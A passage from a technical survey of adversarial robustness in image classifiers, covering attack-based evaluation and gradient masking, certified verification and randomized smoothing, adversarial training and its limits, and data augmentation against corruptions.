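| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
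| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the first model, the three attacks that use gradients give results within half a point of each other. On the second, the cross-entropy attack almost never succeeds, because nearly all its gradients have been rounded to zero. On the third, FAB fails completely and random search does best. The combined figure is lower than the figure for any single attack, because the attacks succeed on partly different images.

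Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, different teams can run the same test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, uses it for its rankings. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and gave two figures for each: the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate, which can be lower if someone has found a stronger attack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

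### Gradient masking

The third model in the table is an extreme case. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off and make the output jump. Its designers wanted to make gradients useless to attackers and largely succeeded, but harmful changes to the image still existed, and random search found them.

In gradient masking, a defence hides the gradient that attacks follow without removing the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes and a way around each. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few levels. An attacker can run the model with the rounding in place but compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good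 enough over many steps. Other defences change the image at random before classifying it, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through a long loop of computations, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. The attacker then rewrites the search in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the loop.

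Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack beats one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with full access.
- Random guessing finds failures that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit at all still fails on some images, although it could replace a photograph of a ship with one of a horse.

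Researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of these signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because some cases of masking show none of the five signs.

### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Most of what researchers know about the reliability of attack tests comes from attempts to repeat them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were all said to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under Athalye and colleagues' new attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy, and the 2018 tests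 did not overturn the claims made for it.

Two years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of those the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.9%, and one digit classifier's fell from 64.25% to zero. The developers of the remaining model had attacked it from 180 random starts, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of theirs. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

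An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way had grown from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked, including an ensemble and several that transform the input. Most were no more accurate under attack than an undefended baseline.

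The attacks Tramèr and colleagues used were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Some teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor predictor of whether the model's answer would change, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A good AutoAttack score is therefore weak evidence that an unusual defence works until somebody has seriously tried to break that design.

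### Evaluation in 2026

Recent studies give some support to the standard test and more reasons to doubt a single score. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 defended models with combinations of attacks that search for the smallest harmful change. This method measures robust accuracy at every limit, while AutoAttack measures it at only one. On the 13 models set aside for testing, their strongest combination lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under the usual L2 limits. Under L-infinity, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more. The familiar L-infinity figures therefore look fairly reliable for ordinary adversarially trained models. The comparison is less informative about masked models because all the new attacks rely on gradients.

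The rankings are much less reliable. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. The model that ranked first over the whole L-infinity curve came sixteenth under L2. A buyer who chooses a model by its leaderboard rank is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, a particular limit and distance measure.

Testers can save computing time by rejecting a new defence if it scores worse under a quick attack than an established defence does under the full attack. More searching can only lower the new defence's score, so it would also score worse under the full attack. This doesn't prove that the new defence is weaker, because the established defence's score is also only an upper bound on its robustness, and a future attack could lower it.

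A tester may learn more by watching an attack in progress. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 images per model, using small classifiers of clothing photographs. The average loss rose in much the same way for adversarially trained models whose robust accuracies differed widely. The number of steps before a model's prediction changed separated them better.

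Gradient masking also still occurs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several recent cases, including diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed once Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and drew enough random samples. Even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

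Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a randomised defence from a network of interacting oscillators. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, they report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without training on adversarial examples. The highest AutoAttack figure among the CIFAR-10 models of Scionis and colleagues was 67.8%. Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, averaged gradients over 20 random draws, and added black-box attacks and other checks for masking. This is far more careful than the typical evaluation of 2018. Still, Talluri recommends at least 50 draws for randomised defences, and the result would be more convincing if outsiders had designed an attack on the oscillators and it had failed.

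### Bound propagation

Defenders can escape this cycle by proving that no attack will work. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) says that "no amount of testing can formally guarantee" good behaviour. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system against a specification, can guarantee it for a specified set of inputs.

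The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. For example, a toy network has one input, x = 0.5, which an attacker may change by up to 0.1. The first layer computes a = 2x and b = x, and the output is the margin a − b − 0.25, which must stay above zero. The input range of 0.4 to 0.6 gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for a and 0.4 to 0.6 for b. The lowest margin compatible with these ranges is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the proof fails.

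Yet the network is robust, because a − b equals x and the true margin therefore never falls below 0.15. The method combined the lowest a with the highest b, although no single input produces both. Such a method is sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are valid but it can't prove everything that is true.

Two methods can tighten the bound. Linear bound propagation keeps track of how a and b depend on x, which in this example gives the exact answer. Branch and bound splits the problem and proves each part separately. For inputs from 0.4 to 0.5, the lower bound on the margin is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05, and for inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 it is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.15. Both are positive, so the proof succeeds. In a real network, the verifier often splits on whether an internal unit is on or off, and the number of cases can double with each split.

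Developers can also train a model so that its robustness is easier to prove. In certified training, the algorithm minimises the worst loss that interval bounds allow, which is practical because these bounds are quick to compute.

### Current certificates and verifiers

Verification tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, came first among seven ranked tools. It won again in 2026 against twelve others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two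 months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came a close second.

The competition report also gives results for image classifiers that Kaulen produced with recent certified training methods. α,β-CROWN had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

| CIFAR-10 network | Limit | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
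|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 36.8% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 35.9% |

At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide one may be more robust. Nobody can tell until a verifier settles more of the undecided images.

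At 8/255 almost no images are undecided, which makes the low figures more troubling. The hardened models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 53% under attack at this limit. This is an upper bound, so it doesn't strictly prove that they are better than the certified networks. But the gap is large, and better proofs can't close it, because the standard certified network is known to fail on at least 63% of images. Training a network so that its robustness can be proved seems to reduce its real robustness considerably, as well as its clean accuracy.

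Verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organisers of VNN-COMP award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026 they counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the 2025 runner-up, and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers do not know the right answer to most problems, so a false proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench is a set of test problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, designed to catch such errors. Talluri reports that it revealed bugs in three established verifiers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

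### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation must follow every layer of a network, which is difficult for large networks. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established as a method for L2 certificates in 2019, needs only the network's predictions. The developer adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common prediction. The certificate applies to this whole voting procedure rather than to the network alone.

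It works because shifting an image slightly also shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds overlap. The vote shares can't change by more than the overlap permits, whatever the network does. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up, the answer is guaranteed within an L2 radius of

R = (σ / 2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

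where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. At that distance the winner's share could in the worst case have fallen to one half and the runner-up's risen to one half.

An L2 radius of 0.64 is larger than the limit of 0.5 commonly used on CIFAR-10. It guarantees much less under L-infinity, because changing every colour value by about 3/255 produces a change of that L2 size.

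The developer also has to estimate p₁ from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p₁ is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about 1.23 with σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies all getting the same answer, the radius would be about 1.9, but the test would take a hundred times as much computation. More noise also increases the radius for given vote shares but makes the image harder to classify.

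### Beyond the certificate

A certificate is valid only for its perturbation set, which may be very small. In one VNN-COMP problem set, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another includes a network that classifies 96% of German traffic signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs from the classes they share with the German signs. A certificate for small pixel changes on German photographs would not rule out that drop.

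*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which makes changes to an image that exceed the certified limit but are still hard for people to see. The model then gives a wrong answer with a "spoofed" certificate. The certificate is still mathematically correct, because every image close to the altered one gets the same wrong answer. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable. Developers can compare certified answers with the right labels on a test set, but they have no labels when the model is in use.

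The specification may also fail to capture what people want. In a VNN-COMP problem set for object detection, a network passes if at least one of its boxes still identifies the right object after the image changes, so it could pass while also reporting a pedestrian who isn't there. Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that correct behaviour is often difficult to state precisely, and a verifier doesn't check whether the property it proves was well chosen.

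Finally, a proof covers a mathematical description of a network, not the complete system that users depend on. A certified sign classifier can still receive a frozen camera frame or pass its answer to faulty braking software. The verified network may also differ from the one in use. For a VNN-COMP problem set on database search, the original system chose between several small networks. Most verifiers could not handle this design, so the researchers trained a single larger network as a replacement, and any proof applies only to that replacement.

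## Adversarial training and the loss that remains after it

The most robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard get their robustness mostly from adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while it learns and train it on the altered inputs. After more than a decade of research on the method, the best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard still fails on more than a quarter of attacked test images, partly because of flaws in the test itself.

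### Early experiments

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in neural networks, also tried training a network on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. The network did slightly better on clean images, but finding each adversarial image required a slow search, which made the method impractical.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with a single step, which they described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

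attacked x = x + ε × sign(gradient of L at x)

This is the FGSM attack that Laugros and colleagues later used. For a linear classifier, it finds the exact worst-case change within an L-infinity limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues generated fresh examples against the network throughout training and gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked digits and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% on clean ones.

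Two comparison networks trained on random noise within the same limit had error rates under attack of 86.2% and 90.4%, about as bad as with no special training, because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. The 17.9% error rate probably understates the adversarially trained network's vulnerability, since it was measured with the same one-step attack used in training. When that network misread an attacked digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

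### One training step

Mądry and colleagues expressed the aim of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise, over the model's weights, E[ max L(x + δ, y) ]

The quantity in the middle is the robust loss, so the training algorithm tries to lower the same number that testers later try to measure. The attacker handles the maximum and the training algorithm handles the minimum. On CIFAR-10, one step usually goes like this:

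1. Take a batch of training images and attack the model in its current state, typically with ten PGD steps of 2/255 each, within a limit of 8/255.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.
4. Throw the attacked images away, because the next step needs examples made against the new weights.

Suppose a linear classifier has two features, each with a weight of 1, and a training input has the values 0.5 and 0.05. The right output is "yes", so the margin is the sum of the two values, 0.55. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 lowers them to 0.4 and −0.05. The margin falls to 0.35, and the logistic loss rises from 0.46 to 0.53.

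The training algorithm now changes each weight in proportion to the attacked value of its feature. With a learning rate (a multiplier for the size of each update) of 1, the first weight rises to 1.17 and the second falls to 0.98. Ordinary training on the clean input would have raised both. The second feature is so small that the attacker can reverse its sign, and more steps on this input would shrink its weight towards zero.

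Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary step.

The method also depends on PGD getting close enough to the maximum. To test whether it does, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. For any one image, the attacks ended at many different altered versions with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. Their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on attacked digits and 46% on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 model, since AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered its accuracy only to 44%.

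### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues' formula contains only attacked inputs, so a developer cannot say how much clean accuracy to give up. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by splitting the robust error in two:

robust error = clean error + share of inputs that are right until an allowed change flips the answer

TRADES, their training method, has a loss with two matching terms:

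TRADES loss = L(x, y) + β × max divergence( output at x, output at x + δ )

The divergence is zero when the model gives the same probabilities before and after the change, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. It doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that gave the same wrong answer everywhere would have a divergence of zero, and only the first term would train it towards the correct answer. The developer sets β, and a higher value favours stability over clean accuracy.

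A two-label classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.8 on a clean image and 0.6 after the attack. The first term of the TRADES loss, the cross-entropy on the clean image, is then 0.22, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.09. The TRADES loss is 0.68 with β = 5, the value Bartoldson and colleagues used, and 0.31 with β = 1. The cross-entropy on the attacked image is 0.51. All three losses describe the same behaviour, so a reported "adversarial loss" is hard to interpret without the formula and the value of β.

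### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting, the rise in loss on new attacked images that Rice and colleagues found, often begins soon after developers first cut the learning rate, which they usually set high at the start of training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows a network whose robust test accuracy jumps right after the first cut, at the hundredth pass through the training data, and then drops significantly. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that clean accuracy remains stable during robust overfitting, so a developer who watches only clean accuracy will not notice the problem.

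The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust accuracy peaks. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, using the error on attacked validation digits to decide when to stop because the error on clean ones had levelled off. On RobustBench, the entry from Rice and colleagues, who recommended early stopping, has a robust accuracy of 53.4%, against 53.1% for TRADES and 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues. The network in the Rice entry is twice as wide as the other two, so early stopping may not explain the whole difference, but the comparison suggests that the stopping point can matter as much as the choice of loss.

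More data also helps, because a network can't memorise images it sees only once. CIFAR-10 has just 50,000 training images, so developers add synthetic ones generated by diffusion models. Huang and colleagues collected figures for networks of similar size, in which robust accuracy is about 55% with no synthetic images, 64% with one million and 67% with 20 million.

### 300 million synthetic images

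Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data. For images of a given quality, one of their laws has the form

loss = A / N^a + B / M^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, M is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. The loss here is the TRADES loss with β = 5.

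According to the scaling laws, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A 79-million-parameter network, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters. For their largest run, Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images and mixed in one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. The resulting model reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

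For perfectly realistic synthetic images, the fitted values of E are about 0.5, which corresponds to roughly 90% robust accuracy. Even getting near that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That estimate is up to a billion times the computing used for the record model, which took a little over 10²¹ operations.

Whether the loss plateaus depends partly on the formula. Only two of the three scaling laws include a floor like E. For one set of realistic images, the law without a floor predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 in the other two laws for the same images. Bartoldson and colleagues stress how similar the three sets of results are, but the results differ on this point, and an extrapolation over nine powers of ten would be weak evidence even if they agreed.

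### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

The better evidence for a limit comes from how people label the attacked images. Under AutoAttack, the record model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the altered versions of those images and got about 64% right on average. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the model got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau.

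The attack did not cause all of those human errors. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so they also misread at least a tenth of the originals. CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and the ones that fool a good model are presumably among the harder ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. They counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set, fewer than the tenth that the average human error suggests. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, often because the attack had produced a recognisable animal or vehicle of another class. The count is rough because it relies on only three people, all from the team.

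The record model has a robust error of 26.3%. It misclassifies 6.3% of the images without any attack, and another 20% only after the attack changes them. Some of these failures are on the 727 invalid images, where a person might well agree with the model. Without those images, its robust accuracy is 79.5%, and the remaining failures, which are clearly the model's, make up 19% of the full test set.

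Nobody knows exactly how low the robust loss should be at this limit, and the answer may differ between models. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may well rise as models improve. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also produce invalid images. Driving the training loss all the way down would then teach the model to label some clear pictures of frogs "bird".

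### The record since 2024

The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 tables has 75.3% robust accuracy. It is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with an added operation from *MeanSparse* (2024), which removes small deviations from the average in the network's internal values. This is meant to weaken attacks greatly with little effect on ordinary images. But the operation also removes the gradient wherever it removes a deviation, which can hide a weakness from AutoAttack.

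The April 2026 version of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard also includes results from an attack that gets around this by using an approximate gradient, as attackers do with rounding. The CIFAR-100 figures come from a separate RobustBench leaderboard.

| Network with MeanSparse added | Before MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
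| *Robust Principles*, CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| *Better Diffusion Models*, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

All three networks had lower robust accuracy after the change, so the unmodified network, at 73.7%, ranked first again on CIFAR-10.

Huang and colleagues trained a classifier using diffusion models' internal values as well as the images they generate. They added a term to the training loss that is lower when the classifier's internal values for an attacked image are closer to those a diffusion model computes for the original. With 50 million synthetic images, their classifier reached 72.0% robust accuracy and 95.1% clean accuracy. The record model used six times as many synthetic images and scored 1.7 points higher on robust accuracy but 1.4 points lower on clean accuracy.

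Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4%, after fitting a new final layer to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The layer classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, and it computes those examples partly from the other images in the same batch. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang recognised that the design masks gradients and built a special attack for it. The original network scored 74.1% under that attack. But the test used only a quarter of the usual images, so the result isn't comparable with the leaderboard. After MeanSparse, it would be reasonable to wait until someone else has attacked the modified network before calling the result a record.

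### The price in clean accuracy

The loss of accuracy that Bunzel measured for 186 hardened models varies widely between test settings. For about half the models, he had no accuracy figure for an untreated network of exactly the same design, so he compared them with a related network. The last column excludes these models.

| Test setting | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap in clean accuracy, all matches | Mean gap, exact matches only |
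|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

The 17.5-point loss for CIFAR-100 looks too high. Bunzel compares the top CIFAR-100 model's accuracy with an unhardened accuracy of 95.3%, the figure he gives for the same stand-in architecture on the much easier CIFAR-10. The 14.0-point figure is more reliable, although it is based on only ten models. Using it lowers the break-even point for CIFAR-100, the share of inputs that attackers must alter before hardening improves overall accuracy, from about 35% to 30%.

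The comparison may also understate the loss from hardening, because some of the hardened models trained on millions of extra images and many have larger networks than the unhardened models they were compared with. The hardened model scored higher in only two of the 184 matched comparisons, each time by 0.4 points.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, however good the training. Their proof uses artificial data, and a small version illustrates the idea. Each example has the label +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. A hundred weak features each have a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

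A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can shift the weak features' average from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the same classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, because the attack only lowers it from 1 to 0.4. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, and is right only 95% of the time even without an attack.

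Distances between examples can't settle whether photographs have the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 classes far enough apart to avoid one, but the artificial data above has a trade-off even though its classes would also look well separated in a sample. The chance that two of its examples with different labels lie within 1.2 of each other, twice the attacker's limit, is less than one in 10²⁰.

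Tianyu Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness creates much of the conflict. That definition requires a model to give the same answer everywhere within the limit, even where the right answer begins to change. They proposed a definition that lets the model's output change along with the true probabilities of the labels.

Experiments show that at least part of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Adversarial training lowered Goodfellow and colleagues' error on clean digits. When Huang and colleagues added their diffusion term to ordinary adversarial training, without synthetic images, clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. Both could not have risen if the trade-off between them were fixed. In Bunzel's tables, the average clean accuracy of hardened CIFAR-10 models rose from 87.1% for those published in 2018 to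 91.4% for those from 2024. Nobody has shown that the loss can be eliminated completely, and it is still large on CIFAR-100.

### Attacks not used in training

A model trained against L-infinity attacks also gains some resistance to L2 attacks. Huang and colleagues took CIFAR-10 models trained only on L-infinity attacks and tested them against L2 attacks with a limit of 0.5. Their robust accuracy ranged from 62% to 74%. The models in Bunzel's table for that test, some of them several years old, averaged 76%.

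The same results are a reason to distrust small improvements. One change of architecture raised robust accuracy under the perturbation limit used in training from 70.7% to 71.1% but lowered it under L2 from 69.8% to 68.7%. In another model, a change to the loss raised accuracy under the training limit from 67.3% to 67.8% but lowered it under L2 from 70.3% to 69.6%. Developers who pursue gains of tenths of a point on one perturbation set may be fitting their models to that set. Huang and colleagues' own method improved accuracy under both limits, and on ImageNet it helped more under L2 than under the training limit.

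Protection is much weaker against attacks that change a few pixels a lot. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests networks on attacks that may alter any 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, by any amount. A network trained on L2 attacks kept 7.5% accuracy under the paper's new attack, and 6.2% when an image had to withstand both of the two strongest attacks to count as correct. These changes can be many times larger than the L2 limit, so the network's developers never claimed it would resist them, but a person can usually still recognise a picture with 20 altered pixels.

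A smaller network trained on few-pixel attacks kept 34.8% accuracy under a stronger attack. Several weaker attacks in the comparison left it with more than 70%, so reporting only those results would have greatly overstated its robustness. Text classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), training only on a weak attack never reduced a stronger attack's success rate to the 10% target.

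### Images that only the network recognises

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of why so much weakness survives. They consider all the possible images to which a network gives a certain label, such as "cat", with a probability above 0.9. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy, using the participation ratio:

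dimension = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

Each variance measures how much the samples spread out in one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. If they spread equally in 20 directions and not at all in the rest, the dimension is 20.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the average is about 3,060, nearly the maximum. Real photographs of a class score about 10. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gives about 20 for photographs and at least 500 for the network. Most of the samples look like noise, so the network confidently classifies as cats a vast number of images that no person would call cats.

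If the set of images that a classifier labels "cat" extends in nearly every dimension of the image space, a typical image is close to it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image to the set is about 500 if the set has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072. The squared distance between two random images is about 512. A photograph of a dog would therefore need only a small change to enter the "cat" set, and an adversarial example is an image changed in this way.

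If this is right, more robust networks should have sets with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks with robust accuracies from zero to 73.7%. The sets of the most robust networks have about 250 dimensions, roughly 25 times as many as real photographs. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the "deer", "dog" and "horse" sets have between 80 and 140 dimensions, and some samples from them are recognisable animals. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, every class has more than 1,300 dimensions and the samples look like noise.

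The method may produce part of this striking correlation. A fragile network becomes confident after only a tiny change to the starting noise, so the samples stay almost as spread out as the noise. A high dimension would then be another symptom of fragility rather than its cause.

The threshold of 0.9 also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often give the right label a probability of 0.95 or more on photographs they classify correctly, while robust networks give it only 0.6 to 0.7. A robust network's "dog" set therefore leaves out many real photographs of dogs that the network classifies correctly. These lower probabilities also raise its clean loss. For a correct answer, the cross-entropy is 0.43 at a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.05 at 0.95.

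None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension of these sets. Training one that way and then attacking it would test the explanation more directly.

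## Data augmentation and robustness to unseen corruptions

Developers can prepare a model for fog or sensor noise without searching for the worst case, because nobody chooses these corruptions to fool the classifier. The usual method is data augmentation, for example training the model on both the original photographs and foggy copies of them.

Suppose a sign classifier recognises stop signs partly by the crisp edges of the letters. Its loss is high on foggy copies of the training images, because fog blurs those edges. Training on these copies gives more weight to features that survive the fog, such as the eight-sided outline. After training on enough of them, fog changes the classifier's output much less.

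In adversarial training, an attack picks each change to do the most damage to the current model. Ordinary augmentation picks changes at random, whatever the model's weaknesses. For small changes, this makes an enormous difference. If random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every feature of a linear classifier, then

average loss ≈ clean loss + ½ × p × (1 − p) × σ² × (sum of the squared weights)

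where p is the probability of the right label. For the classifier with 100 features and a margin of 0.8, p is 0.69, and noise of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.001. The worst change of 0.1 per feature raises it by 0.43, about 400 times as much. Training on the noisy copies would give the algorithm almost no reason to change the weights. Augmentation therefore works mainly with changes that are large enough to see.

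### Ways to alter an image

The simplest transforms shift, mirror or rotate a photograph, or change its colours. AutoAugment learns which combinations to use, while TrivialAugment picks them at random and works at least as well. Random Erasing blanks out part of the image. Developers also add noise to the whole image or, as in Patch Gaussian, only to a patch.

Other methods mix images. Mixup blends two photographs and their labels, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another. AugMix sends copies of a single photograph through different chains of simple transforms and blends the results. The full AugMix method also penalises the model when its outputs differ between versions of the same photograph.

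Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. One network turns both pictures into feature values, and a second network turns the adjusted values back into an image. In a common version, the adjustment is

new value = painting's spread × (value − photograph's mean) / photograph's spread + painting's mean

Repainting a photograph in the style of a painting rescales the photograph's values to the painting's mean and standard deviation. If the photograph's mean is 4 and its standard deviation is 2, a value of 6 is one standard deviation above the mean. If the painting's mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 3, that value becomes 13. A repainted stop sign keeps its shape but loses its texture, so the classifier has to learn the shape.

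Developers can also add images from a generative model to the training data, as they did for the record-setting adversarially trained networks. These images give the model more examples without teaching it to ignore any particular change.

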